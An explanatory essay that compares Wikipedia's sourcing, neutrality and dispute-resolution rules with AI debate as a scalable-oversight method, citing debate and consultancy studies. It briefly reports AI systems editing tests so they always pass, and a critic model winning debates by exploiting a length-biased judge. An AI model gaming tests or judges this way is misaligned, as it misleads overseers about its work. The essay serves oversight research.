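# Wikipedia's talk-page and dispute-resolution rules as a model for debate between AI systems

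## What is being compared, and why?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. They often disagree about what an article should contain, and they have built up a large body of rules for arguing these disagreements out from published sources. AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a person or a weaker AI system judges between them. Anyone who designs such a debate has to make decisions such as what the two sides may assert without support and whether one of them may give way. Wikipedia's editors have had to make the same decisions, and since 2001 they have tested them on people who badly wanted to win, so their rules are a natural place to look for ways to make AI debates easier to judge correctly.

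### Articles, talk pages and editors

*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), a statistical summary for the Pew Research Center, reports that Wikipedia had more than 66 million articles in 342 languages as of December 2025, about 7 million of them in English. More than 600,000 account holders had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days, and 45% of them worked on the English edition, which researchers have studied most. Approved bots, which handle tasks such as fixing links and undoing vandalism, made nearly 40% of the edits in 2024.

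Each Wikipedia article has a revision history and a talk page. *Community, Consensus, Coercion, Control* (Kriplean, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2007) describes the revision history as a record of every change, with its time, the contributor's name and a short comment. Anyone can read it, and an editor who objects to a change can revert the page to an earlier version. When two sides keep reverting each other, Wikipedians call it an edit war. The talk page is a public discussion page attached to the article (Talk:Australia for the article on Australia), where editors propose changes, object to them and sign each comment with a name and a time.

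Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to decide what an article should contain. Administrators, a smaller group of trusted editors, can delete or lock pages and block people from editing. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel, makes binding decisions about how editors behave, but under Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy it does not take cases about content. So editors have to persuade one another. Kriplean and colleagues studied a sample of busy talk pages and concluded that seeking consensus is the basic work editors do together. They also found plenty of manoeuvring, in which groups of editors used ambiguities in the policies to keep control of a text. Arguments over policy were concentrated on very few pages. In the November 2006 data they used, talk pages with 250 or more revisions made up 0.3% of all talk pages but contained 51.1% of the links to Wikipedia policies.

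Under Wikipedia's talk page guidelines, editors should discuss how the views found in reliable sources ought to appear in the article, rather than argue their own view of a controversy. If two editors disagree about whether a herbal remedy works, reporting personal experience does little to help either case. They have to find published reviews and discuss what those reviews conclude and how far to rely on them. The guidelines allow some speculation and personal knowledge where these might prompt further investigation, but an editor who doubts a statement often does better to ask for a reference than to argue against it.

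Wikipedia's editors have also decided that people should write its articles. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that in March 2026 a discussion among more than 40 editors led to a guideline barring text from large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, from new and existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions first. Almost everything researchers know about how Wikipedia's rules work therefore concerns people.

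### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding output that a person or an automatic check marks as good. This works well when the check is reliable, as with a proof that a computer can verify. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many choices that the instructions don't cover. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the analysis around the most surprising one, and even an expert would find the finished work very difficult to judge. Mistakes in the reward can also cause problems. The paper notes that when programming exercises are slightly misconfigured, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass.

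Scalable oversight refers to methods that could let weaker supervisors reliably judge more capable AI systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) expected any solution to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. They use medical advice as an example. A language model has learned from far more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from a great deal of debunked research and uninformed talk, and a layperson has no straightforward way to tell which of these an answer is based on.

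Researchers call it an information gap when the AI systems can read a text that the judge cannot, and a capability gap when the systems are more able than the judge. Early theory focused on computing power, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage of future systems will probably lie more in facts about the world that they have learned and people have not. That would make the real problem more like the one an outsider faces with a well-read editor.

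*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two capable AI systems. Both receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater wins only if the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to know or look for these facts, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to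 refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments to settle. They mainly intended debate to be used for training. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, and a model that has learned to give answers that survive debate can later answer without one.

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the second debater adds anything. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to the everyday case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Tests of either method need questions whose answers somebody already knows. Bowman and colleagues recommend tasks at which the model beats an ordinary person but not an expert. In their setup, ordinary people supervise the model, and researchers consult experts or an answer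 key only at the end, to check the result.

The comparison comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which debaters and consultants had read a text that the judges had not. When people filled these roles, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With AI systems in the same roles, the advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy), at least in part because the models of the time were poor at defending a wrong answer.

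Models have since become much better at arguing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as both debater and consultant on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after), and weaker AI models showed no consistent gain from debate when they acted as judges. A judge who picks the true statement out of two 57.6% of the time is still a poor supervisor, so there is much room for better rules.

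### The problem they share

A contested talk page and an AI debate pose the same problem of how to get the truth from parties who know more than the person deciding and have a stake in the decision. On Wikipedia, that person is often a closer, an uninvolved editor who reads a finished discussion and states its outcome. For example, a closer may know nothing about a medieval battle, while the editors arguing over the article may have read about it for years and may care a great deal which side the article blames, perhaps because of their nationality.

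The judge of an AI debate is in much the same position as the closer of a Wikipedia discussion. Neither can redo all the reading or see the participants' motives, but both can check particular claims if participants have to make claims that a less informed person can check. For example, a closer can use a citation to the right page of a respected history even if the editor who supplied it has a grudge.

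Without such rules, participants compete at whatever sways the decider. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports preliminary experiments that put no limits on the critic, a model tasked with finding fault with another model's answer. The critic soon dominated the game by producing long-winded text, because the judge, also a model, was biased towards length. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. The paper concludes that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

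Wikipedia's talk page guidelines warn against this tactic. An editor who keeps repeating the same posts may be guilty of "bludgeoning" the discussion, and anyone who writes at length risks being ignored or misunderstood. The parallel is imperfect because human editors can punish a wall of text by not reading it, whereas the model judge rewarded it.

### Where they differ

Wikipedia has many editors, who often stay for years and choose their own side. In AI debate, the debaters are usually two copies of one model, and the experimenter assigns each a side. Carro and colleagues had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for the true statement and another for the false one, for three turns each. They also had to instruct both copies to keep to a consistent position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement.

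When an AI debater is assigned a side, the judge learns nothing from which side it defends. An experienced Wikipedia editor's support for a view is at least weak evidence that the view has merit, and the editor has a reputation to lose by misquoting a source. Two copies of one model are also likely to have the same blind spots, while a newcomer can join a talk page with a book that neither side had read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes two looser arrangements: an "open consultancy", in which the consultant picks which answer to defend, and an "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway.

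Wikipedia editors can also stop arguing, because dispute resolution is voluntary and has no deadlines. They may compromise, take a break or leave for good. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, a debater that changes its answer halfway through, say from Alaska to Hawaii, loses. They grant that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they were interested in the end point of training, when both models already open with the best argument available.

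Another difference is that the rules of a training debate help shape the debater itself over many rounds. Wikipedia's rules apply to people who already have their own motives, and the heaviest penalty is a ban. A loophole that a few editors exploit now and then is a nuisance, but training would tend to turn exploiting the same loophole into a habit, as happened with the long-winded critic.

The most important difference is in their aims. An essay in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes the encyclopedia's neutrality as a faithful and proportional summary of the best available sources, which it distinguishes from pure objectivity. A supervisor of AI systems needs the correct answer. A faithful summary will usually provide it when the literature on a question is good. But if the published sources are mistaken, editors can follow every rule and produce an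 article that repeats the mistake. They also have nothing to summarise when nobody has published on a subject, such as a newly written piece of software.

In *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*, Seskir (2026) describes a thought experiment in which scientists and AI systems maintain a shared account of their field, partly on Wikipedia's pattern. Seskir argues that original scientific claims would need procedures beyond Wikipedia's synthesis of existing sources, and that researchers could agree that the account represented their dispute fairly while still disagreeing about how to resolve it. That agreement would be a success on Wikipedia, but the judge of an AI debate still has to pick an answer.

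### The evidence available

As of December 2026, no published work appears to use Wikipedia's rules as a whole as a protocol for debate between AI systems. The closest is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), in which two models share the aim of finding the correct answer, look for the crux (the specific point that their disagreement depends on) and can both change their answers. Other work relates to individual parts of the rules. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters cited reference sources they were given, somewhat as Wikipedia editors do, though the design was not based on Wikipedia. *Seeing Like an AI*, by Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy and found that they detected biased edits with only 64% accuracy. That work first appeared in July 2024, and current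 models are far more capable than the ones it tested.

The comparison needs separate evidence on how people behave under Wikipedia's rules and on how AI models and their judges behave in debates. A rule that works for Wikipedia editors may be worth trying with AI debaters, but only an experiment with AI debaters can show whether it works for them.

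## How do Wikipedia's rules make opposed editors argue from sources?

Wikipedia's three core content policies are neutral point of view, verifiability and no original research. They limit what an article may contain and so determine which arguments are worth making on its talk page. Under Wikipedia's talk page guidelines, someone who keeps arguing for a point that does not meet the policies is usually misusing the page.

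### Neutral point of view

According to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), neutrality was the first policy that English Wikipedia's editors wrote, in February 2001. Articles must present all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a subject, fairly and in proportion, without siding with any of them. Editors cannot agree to set the policy aside. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger quotes the policy's wording from around 2026, including the line "Wikipedia aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them".

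Under this policy, editors cannot argue that an article should endorse a view because it is right, or leave out a significant view because it is wrong. They have to settle how prominent each view is in reliable sources. Two editors who will never agree on whether a tax was fair can still agree that most economic historians consider it unfair, because both can check the same books.

Articles give each view space according to its prominence in those sources, not its popularity among editors or the general public. Wikipedians call this due weight. If most people in a country trust a folk cure that the medical literature rejects, the article on the disease still follows the literature. Wikipedia's no original research policy includes a rough test from Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder. An editor should easily find a majority view in standard reference works, and should easily be able to name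 prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and the editor can prove it.

Editors can also give a view too much weight by describing it in more detail than its rivals, placing it near the top or choosing pictures that favour it. Suppose an article reported that Simon Wiesenthal considered the Holocaust a programme of extermination and that David Irving disputed this. The article would create a false balance by setting one man against another, when practically all historians agree with Wiesenthal on this point. Under the present wording, which Sanger quotes in another essay, editors need not present fringe theories alongside mainstream scholarship "as if they were of equal validity". Sanger contrasts this with an early version, which said an article should not "state,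 imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct".

Editors state a fact without attribution when reliable sources do not contest it, and they attribute an opinion to the person who holds it. Where sources disagree, Wikipedia's verifiability policy recommends the form "John Smith argues X, while Paul Jones maintains Y". But attribution can make a settled fact look doubtful, as it would if an article described the Earth's orbit around the Sun as one astronomer's belief. Editors can sometimes avoid an argument by replacing a judgement with the fact behind it. For example, they can look up who had the highest batting average in a period instead of arguing about who was the best baseball player.

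### Verifiability and the burden of proof

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that other people be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable published source. An editor who is certain of a fact, or who saw it happen, still cannot add it until such a source has published it. The burden of proof falls on whoever adds material or restores it after a removal, so that editor cannot answer an objection with "prove me wrong". If the burden fell on objectors, anyone could fill an article with claims that nobody had yet disproved.

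The editor meets the burden with an inline citation, ideally with a page number, to a source that explicitly contains the information. Quotations always need a citation, and so does anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Anyone may remove material that lacks a required citation, although adding a "citation needed" tag first and allowing some time is often more considerate. Editors should immediately remove contentious, poorly sourced claims about living people.

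The burden can shift during a dispute. Once an editor has supplied a source that they believe in good faith to be sufficient, anyone who removes the material has to name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or one that does not support the claim. Surprising claims need more than one good source. The policy lists warning signs of such claims, including that a claim contradicts the prevailing view in its field, especially when its supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them.

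Editors who want to include disputed material must cite a good source and also win consensus for including it. Notabilias' *'But it's sourced'* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, shows that these were still separate duties in December 2026. It describes a sentence that an editor removed even though nobody had questioned the fact or the trade-press profile cited for it. The sentence's supporters still had to persuade others that it improved the article.

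Editors may not reject a reliable source because it is expensive or hard to find. This rule could favor an editor who has the source, since the others would have to take that editor's word for what it says. So when editors disagree about whether a source supports a passage in the article, whoever has the source should provide the relevant quotations.

### No original research

Wikipedia's no original research policy, as it stood in April 2024, forbids editors from using sourced statements to build a new argument, even if every sentence has a citation. If one source states A and another states B, an article may not combine them to suggest C unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the same subject.

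The policy illustrates this with the United Nations. An editor might write that the UN exists to maintain peace *but* that there have been 160 wars since its creation, or that there have been *only* 160 wars. Both versions use the same facts, but the first implies that the UN has failed and the second that it has succeeded. In a longer example, based on a real article, one author accuses another of plagiarism, and a Wikipedia editor uses a Harvard writing manual to show that the accused author did not plagiarize by the manual's definition. The manual is a good source, but it does not discuss that dispute, so the editor would need a published source that applied the manual to the case.

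An editor can't argue that a conclusion belongs in an article merely because it follows from the sources, though routine arithmetic is allowed. Articles may use primary sources, such as diaries, court records or the report of a new experiment, only for plain descriptions that any educated person could check. Any interpretation of them has to come from a secondary source.

The policy keeps out sound inferences along with bad ones, but it makes articles easier for outsiders to check. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can confirm that a book contains a statement, but deciding whether statements from two books together imply a third usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

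The ban on editors putting their own analysis into articles does not apply to talk pages, where they have to analyse sources to decide which ones to use. They may point out that a study is old or that its methods were weak.

### How editors should treat each other

Wikipedia also has norms for conduct, because its content policies won't help much if editors spend their time insulting each other or undoing each other's work. The best known is to comment on content, not on the contributor. An editor should explain what is wrong with an edit and how to fix it, without discussing the character or motives of the person who made it. According to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, complaints about behaviour distract from a discussion of content and may inflame it. Editors should raise them on the other person's talk page first, and then at a noticeboard if that fails.

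Editors should also assume good faith, which Wikipedia's guideline defines as assuming that people are not deliberately trying to hurt Wikipedia, even when their actions do harm. This assumption is about motives, so editors do not have to accept each other's claims. An editor can treat a misquotation as an honest mistake and still remove it.

Editors should explain every change unless the reason is obvious, usually in the short edit summary that appears in the page's history. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, as worded in May 2024, an explanation is especially important when an editor reverts good-faith work, because it shows what a new version would have to address. After a first revert, the editor whose change was reverted should try a compromise that addresses the objection. If they can't think of one, or someone reverts that too, the next step is a new section on the talk page. With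 a few exceptions, such as undoing vandalism, repeated reverting breaks the rules even when every revert is explained. Editors also have a practical reason to talk, since almost all the later stages of dispute resolution require evidence of a real discussion.

In talk-page discussions, "I just like it" and "I just don't like it" usually carry no weight. Editors are supposed to judge consensus by the quality of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies, and a statement of taste contains no argument. If someone objects that a paragraph overstates a review's findings, another editor can reread the review and reword the paragraph. A bare dislike gives other editors nothing to check or correct, even if ten people share it.

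These norms have changed little since 2024. In December 2025 *Please do not bite the newcomers*, a Wikipedia page about treating new editors well, still advised editors to assume good faith and explain reverts. AI is a more recent concern, and by June 2026 Wikipedia's page on large language models strongly discouraged editors from using a model to write talk-page comments without saying so. The page also allowed others to hide comments that a model had obviously generated.

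### An invented dispute

Suppose the trout in the fictional Lake Venn declined after a salmon farm opened there in 1998. Marta has fished the lake for thirty years and blames the farm. Colin thinks the water became too warm.

Marta adds the sentence "The salmon farm destroyed the lake's trout" to the article. Editors presume her edit has consensus until someone objects. Colin removes it the next day, explaining in his edit summary that it has no source and that he doubts one exists. Wikipedia's verifiability policy allows this, and he does not have to show that the farm was harmless. If Marta wants the sentence back, she has to find a citation for it.

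She tries a compromise, stating that the farm opened in 1998 and that annual trout catches fell from 8,000 that year to 4,000 in 2003. She cites a newspaper for the opening and official statistics for the catches. Colin reverts this too. Both facts have sources, but putting them side by side implies that the farm caused the decline, and neither source makes that connection. This is original research for the same reason as the sentence about the UN and its wars.

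Marta now opens a section on the talk page and writes that she watched the trout disappear and that Colin probably works for the farm. Her experience is a good reason to look for sources, but it cannot support a sentence in the article. Her remark about Colin breaks the norm of commenting on content rather than on other editors. If she has evidence for it, she should take it to the conflict-of-interest noticeboard. Colin replies that the passage makes the lake sound ruined and that he just doesn't like it, which is not an argument from sources either. Priya, a third editor who has been following the page, asks both of them what researchers have published about the decline.

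Marta finds two review articles and a university textbook, all of which attribute most of the decline to parasites from the farm. Colin finds a peer-reviewed paper by a hydrologist, Elena Ruiz, who argues that warmer water did more of the damage. One of the reviews discusses the paper at length. Marta also has a leaflet from an anglers' campaign and Colin has a press release from the farm, but they drop both because the independent sources cover the same points better.

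Colin suggests writing that scientists disagree about whether the farm or warmer water was to blame. This would be false balance, since it would put one paper on a level with two reviews and a textbook. Marta would rather leave Ruiz out, but neutrality does not allow that either. Ruiz's argument has a named supporter and a serious discussion in the literature, which makes it a significant minority view. They eventually agree on this:

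> Annual trout catches in Lake Venn halved between 1998 and 2003. Reviews of the research attribute most of the decline to parasites from a salmon farm that opened in 1998. The hydrologist Elena Ruiz has argued that warmer water was the larger cause.

Each sentence has a citation, and "halved" is allowed as routine arithmetic. The opening of the farm can appear next to the decline because the reviews connect the two. The loaded word "destroyed" is gone. Marta still blames the farm and Colin still blames the heat, but they have agreed on a description of the research, which either can check by reading the same four works.

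### The argument over which sources count

Colin could have attacked Marta's sources instead of looking for his own. If he had discovered that the textbook's author once campaigned against fish farms, he could have argued for excluding the book. If he had then got one of the reviews excluded, Ruiz's view would have made up a larger share of the remaining literature, and the article would have had to give it more room. So the rules may only shift the argument from whether a claim is true to whether its sources are reliable.

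Wikipedia's editors know about this problem. In the essay *Verifiability, and truth*, some of them admit that "we pass the buck on to third parties" who are trusted to establish the facts. *Neutral point of view*, a page on the site where Wikipedia and its sister projects coordinate, notes that the limits on which views are worth mentioning can themselves cause conflict.

Under Wikipedia's rules, Colin can't get a source excluded just by showing that it is biased, because a reliable source does not have to be neutral. Colin would need to show something more, such as a poor reputation for checking facts or a lack of editorial oversight. Otherwise, editors deal with a source's bias by attributing its opinions and weighing them against the rest of the literature. They don't have to use every reliable source, though, and a source can be reliable for one claim but not another. A newspaper may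 be fine for the date a hospital opened but a poor source on whether a treatment works.

Editors discuss the reliability of some sources so often that they keep a summary of the results, called the perennial sources list. The list is not a policy, and its ratings can change. As of June 2025, it recorded ten discussions of Salon, an American online magazine, with no consensus on whether it was reliable. Editors considered Salon biased or opinionated, so anyone who used it was supposed to attribute its statements. They rated Science-Based Medicine, a website about medical claims, as generally reliable because it has a credible editorial board and detailed guidelines, and other reliable sources cite it. They had still debated it formally in 2019 and again in 2025.

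Arguing about a source's reliability is somewhat better than arguing about truth directly. Editors can more easily find out whether a magazine corrects its mistakes than whether its politics are right, and they can reuse the answer in later disputes. But a reputation for accuracy is partly a matter of opinion, and editors have good reason to contest a rating that affects hundreds of articles.

Sanger's essay makes the broader complaint that Wikipedia's consensus process often settles which view is right, when it should settle only how to describe the competing views. One example is the article on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that no evidence supported a laboratory's involvement. Sanger considers that claim widely disputed, including by the FBI and the US Department of Energy. Sanger adds that in discussions in 2025, editors cited an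 earlier consensus to keep newer intelligence findings out of the article's introduction, apparently because including them would have given them undue weight.

The distinction is useful, and Marta and Colin ended up following it, but it probably would not have resolved the laboratory dispute. To describe the significant views in proportion, editors first have to decide how much weight to give an intelligence agency's assessment compared with papers by virologists. Under the verifiability policy, academic and peer-reviewed publications are usually the most reliable sources on science and medicine, which favours the virologists. Someone who expects the best evidence to be in intelligence files will think this ranking prejudges the question. Appealing to neutrality won't settle that disagreement, because editors judge neutrality by what reliable sources have published.

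## What happens when editors cannot agree?

Marta and Colin settled the wording about Lake Venn with some help from Priya. If Colin had refused it, they could have brought in outside editors in several ways. As of May 2024, the usual order was the talk page, a third opinion, a specialist noticeboard, the dispute resolution noticeboard, a request for comment and finally arbitration. Editors can skip some of these steps, and several steps produce only advice.

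### From the talk page to arbitration

Anyone can join a talk-page discussion, with no preliminary steps. Either side can also post an invitation on the talk page of a WikiProject, a group of editors who look after one subject. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of Wikipedia disputes, notes that editors can tag an article, or a single phrase in it, as disputed for accuracy or neutrality. Whatever the participants agree on becomes the consensus. An editor who ignores the discussion and keeps restoring disputed text risks sanctions.

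If exactly two editors have discussed a question thoroughly and are stuck, either can ask for a third opinion. Under the rules on Wikipedia's third opinion page, the request should be one or two neutral lines that read as if both editors had written them. A volunteer with no relevant history with the article or the editors reads the arguments and replies on the talk page. Either editor is free to ignore the reply. If no volunteer responds within six days, the request may be removed from the list, and the editors can relist it only once.

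Specialist noticeboards deal with questions about a particular policy. After failing to agree with Colin, Marta could ask at the no original research noticeboard whether her catch figures imply a cause that no source states. Editors who know that policy well would give their views, which would carry weight on the talk page but not bind anyone. She should not then try other boards in the hope of a better answer, a practice Wikipedia's consensus policy calls forum shopping, or "asking the other parent".

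At the dispute resolution noticeboard, a volunteer moderates a discussion between two or more editors and suggests compromises. According to the noticeboard's FAQ, the parties must already have discussed the matter extensively, and a single day's exchange or one or two replies is not enough. Taking part is optional, the volunteer has no special powers, and nobody can enforce the resulting agreement. Under DRN Rule B, one of the noticeboard's sets of ground rules, mediation fails if a party edits the article during the mediation. A bot closes inactive cases after 14 days. Wikipedia's advice on when to use the noticeboard is inconsistent. Its dispute resolution requests guide recommends the noticeboard for complex disputes, while its consensus policy describes it as generally limited to simple ones.

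A request for comment puts a specific question to the whole community, such as "Should the article attribute most of the decline to parasites from the farm?" Amy Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (2019), describes the process. When a talk-page discussion fails, an editor writes a neutral question there and adds a tag. A bot then lists the question publicly and notifies a random selection of editors who have volunteered to comment. Anyone may reply, normally for 30 days, and an uninvolved editor may then close the discussion and state the outcome. The noticeboard FAQ calls a request for comment "a more or less definitive process", although editors can reopen the question later.

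Arbitration is the last resort. Whoever requests it has to show that they have tried the other reasonable steps and that the dispute is not about an article's content. The Arbitration Committee can judge behaviour, interpret policy and ban people from editing. Its decisions override consensus within that scope. The committee could not decide what killed the trout, but it could ban Colin if he spent years deleting the passage against a clear consensus and nobody else had managed to stop him.

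### Why editors have to talk first

According to the noticeboard FAQ, prior discussion is required because talking often settles the dispute and saves volunteers the work. The discussion also leaves a written record of each side's case. It must be both recent and extensive, so editors cannot rely on an argument that ended long ago.

Making editors talk first settles the easy disputes, but in harder ones outsiders may face a very long thread by the time anyone invites them, which can make the dispute harder to judge. In *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) draw on earlier research to argue that long exchanges discourage the neutral editors who could get a dispute moving again. When neither the rules nor the sources favour one side, whoever keeps arguing longest often wins.

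### Content, conduct and the limits of arbitration

Wikipedia's dispute resolution page separates disputes about content from disputes about conduct. A dispute is about conduct if there would be no real disagreement once an editor stopped behaving badly, and about content if the main problem is that two editors cannot agree on the text. Volunteers at the dispute resolution noticeboard do not take complaints about behaviour, and the administrators' noticeboards do not take questions about content, so Marta cannot win the argument about the trout by proving that Colin was rude. Repeatedly refusing to discuss a change counts as a conduct problem because it prevents the content process from working.

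In practice, editors find it hard to separate an argument from the conduct of the person making it. Cho and colleagues asked five Wikipedians to read a real dispute about whether French is an official language of Vatican City, in which one participant had used a sockpuppet, an extra account posing as a different person. Two of the readers trusted that participant's arguments less as a result. Two others did not mind as long as the account had done no harm, and the fifth was torn. Both reactions are reasonable. Proof of deception is a good reason to doubt a claim readers have to take on trust, but it matters little when they can check the claim against a source.

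The Arbitration Committee follows the same division and rules on conduct, not content. Until late 2003, Jimmy Wales alone settled all major disputes (Steven Zhang, *Dispute resolution – where we're at*, Signpost, 2012). He then handed the job to two committees, one for mediation and one for arbitration. If arbitrators ruled on content, they would need to understand every subject that editors argue about, and their elections would probably become contests over what articles should say. Editors instead decide content by consensus, and the conduct rules enforce those decisions. Colin may still disagree with the outcome of a request for comment, but he may not keep reverting it.

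Arbitration can still change an article indirectly, because banning an editor changes who is left to argue about it. Editors also may not accept an arbitration panel. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014) examines a similar committee that the Spanish edition's editors abolished after two years.

### How a closer decides

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, a closer gives most weight to people who explain their position in terms of the site's policies. Many discussions include a poll, but the closer is not supposed to just count the votes.

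Suppose fourteen people answer the question about Lake Venn. Nine want the article to name the farm as the only cause, and their reason is that everyone who lives nearby knows it was. Five reply that the reviews attribute most of the decline to the farm, not all of it, and that one review discusses Ruiz's paper on warmer water at length. A closer could find a consensus for the five, because the nine have offered no support that counts under the policies. The closer needs to understand the policies and check what the reviews contain, but does not need to know what killed the trout.

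Not all closers apply this rule the same way. Amy Zhang reports interviews with ten of the most frequent closers. Six stressed that a request for comment is not a vote, while two thought the majority still mattered. Seven said they carefully considered policy. One said bad closes come mainly from people with strong views, who may ignore arguments they dislike and write up their own opinion as the result.

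A closer can also find that there is no consensus. The article then usually keeps the wording it had before the proposal, with exceptions where a mistake could do more harm. For example, editors often remove contentious material about a living person if they cannot agree to keep it. The default to the old wording favours editors who prefer it. If the article had blamed warmer water for years, Colin would gain from a discussion that ended without consensus. The consensus policy treats filibustering as disruptive, but other editors may struggle to tell it from sincere stubbornness. In the AI debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge has to pick a winner, so neither debater can gain from such a default.

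An editor who objects to a close normally asks the closer about it first, and can then request a review at the administrators' noticeboard. The editor can also start a new request for comment, although other editors frown on doing this soon after the last one. Amy Zhang found a list, maintained mainly by two editors, of 80 reviewed closes from 2011 to mid-2017, about 1% of the requests in the period studied. Reviewers upheld 40% of the closes, and 25% were withdrawn, overturned, reverted or reopened. The list includes only closes that someone challenged, so these figures do not show how often closers get it wrong in general.

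### How many requests reach a decision

The main study of this process is *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, for which Im, Zhang and colleagues (2018) collected 7,316 requests for comment that editors of English Wikipedia made between 2011 and 2017. Amy Zhang was a co-author, and the thesis gives the detailed results. The researchers could classify the outcomes of 7,087 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
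|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor formally closed the discussion | 4,086 | 57.65% |
| An editor ended it informally by removing the tag | 672 | 9.48% |
| It went stale, and a bot removed the tag | 2,329 | 32.86% |

Editors never formally closed 42% of the requests. Some did not need a formal close, because the answer was obvious or the person who asked had withdrawn the question. The third that went stale probably includes a few settled disputes too, since people sometimes agree and forget to remove the tag. The other unclosed requests left editors without an answer.

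To find out why some requests were never formally closed, the researchers read a random sample of 40 of them. In 22, participants had commented on how the discussion was going. In 14 of those, the person who started the request had caused a problem, such as by asking a vague question, using biased wording or trying to recruit sympathetic editors. Bickering had made another four hard for newcomers to follow, and in the remaining four the consensus was so clear that a formal close seemed unnecessary. The other 18 requests contained no explicit clue, and the researchers suspected that outsiders were not interested in them.

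Six of the ten closers interviewed also said that not knowing enough about the subject could be an obstacle, and six described discussions too complicated to make sense of. Some avoided contentious cases because they expected the losing side to pursue them afterwards. One closed a dispute between two large factions, and people later cited it as a reason to oppose the closer's application for a role on the site.

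The researchers also built a statistical model to predict which requests would go stale. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always guessing that a request would be resolved. Requests that attracted experienced editors were somewhat more likely to be resolved, and those with many comments were slightly less likely, but all these relationships were weak. They do not show that recruiting experienced editors would have helped resolve a failing discussion, because experienced editors may prefer questions that are easier to answer.

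### The cost in time and labour

The average request in the study drew about 34 comments from 12 people, and more than half of the participants had never edited that talk page before. The largest drew 2,375 comments from 831 people. Requests that ended in a formal close took 46 days on average, including 17 days after the last comment spent waiting for someone to close them.

Closers said their most complicated cases took several hours, sometimes spread over more than one day. In a separate trial, Amy Zhang gave experienced closers a tool for summarising discussions piece by piece. The six who worked alone spent between 28 minutes and 2 hours 38 minutes using it on discussions of 45 to 139 comments. Few people do this work regularly. The study counted 759 closers over seven years, and 57% had closed only one request, while the most active account had closed 352. Zhang said in *Why some Wikipedia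 disputes go unresolved*, an MIT News article from 2018, that too few people were willing to take on the longer and more consequential cases.

Editors opened about two requests for comment a day in 2024, down from three before 2021, according to Wikipedia's FAQ on the process. Delays remained common. In late May 2024, Wikipedia's closure requests page listed a discussion about the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League that had begun 46 days earlier. By then, more than two weeks had passed since an editor wrote that the consensus seemed fairly clear but that an administrator should close the discussion.

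Mediation has had similar staffing problems. In April 2012, Steven Zhang, a Wikimedia Foundation fellow studying dispute resolution, surveyed editors, who rated both their own experiences and the processes' effectiveness poorly. About 70% of respondents had volunteered in dispute resolution at some point, but only 40% had done so in the previous month. That August, Zhang introduced a structured request form with word limits and a bot to manage cases at the dispute resolution noticeboard. The success rate rose from about 48% in May to over 64%, and first responses came 67% sooner. But the number of volunteers fell by 20%, and Zhang concluded that those who remained had just worked harder. Without a comparison group, the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new form.

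English Wikipedia closed its formal Mediation Committee in 2018. *Farewell, Mediation Committee* (Pythoncoder, 2018) reports that the editor who closed the discussion about ending the committee found wide support for the argument that requests for comment now resolved disputes better. That editor also noted that many editors considered the committee opaque and bureaucratic. The informal noticeboard stayed open, but its volunteers still have to read the whole dispute and understand Wikipedia's customs before they can help.

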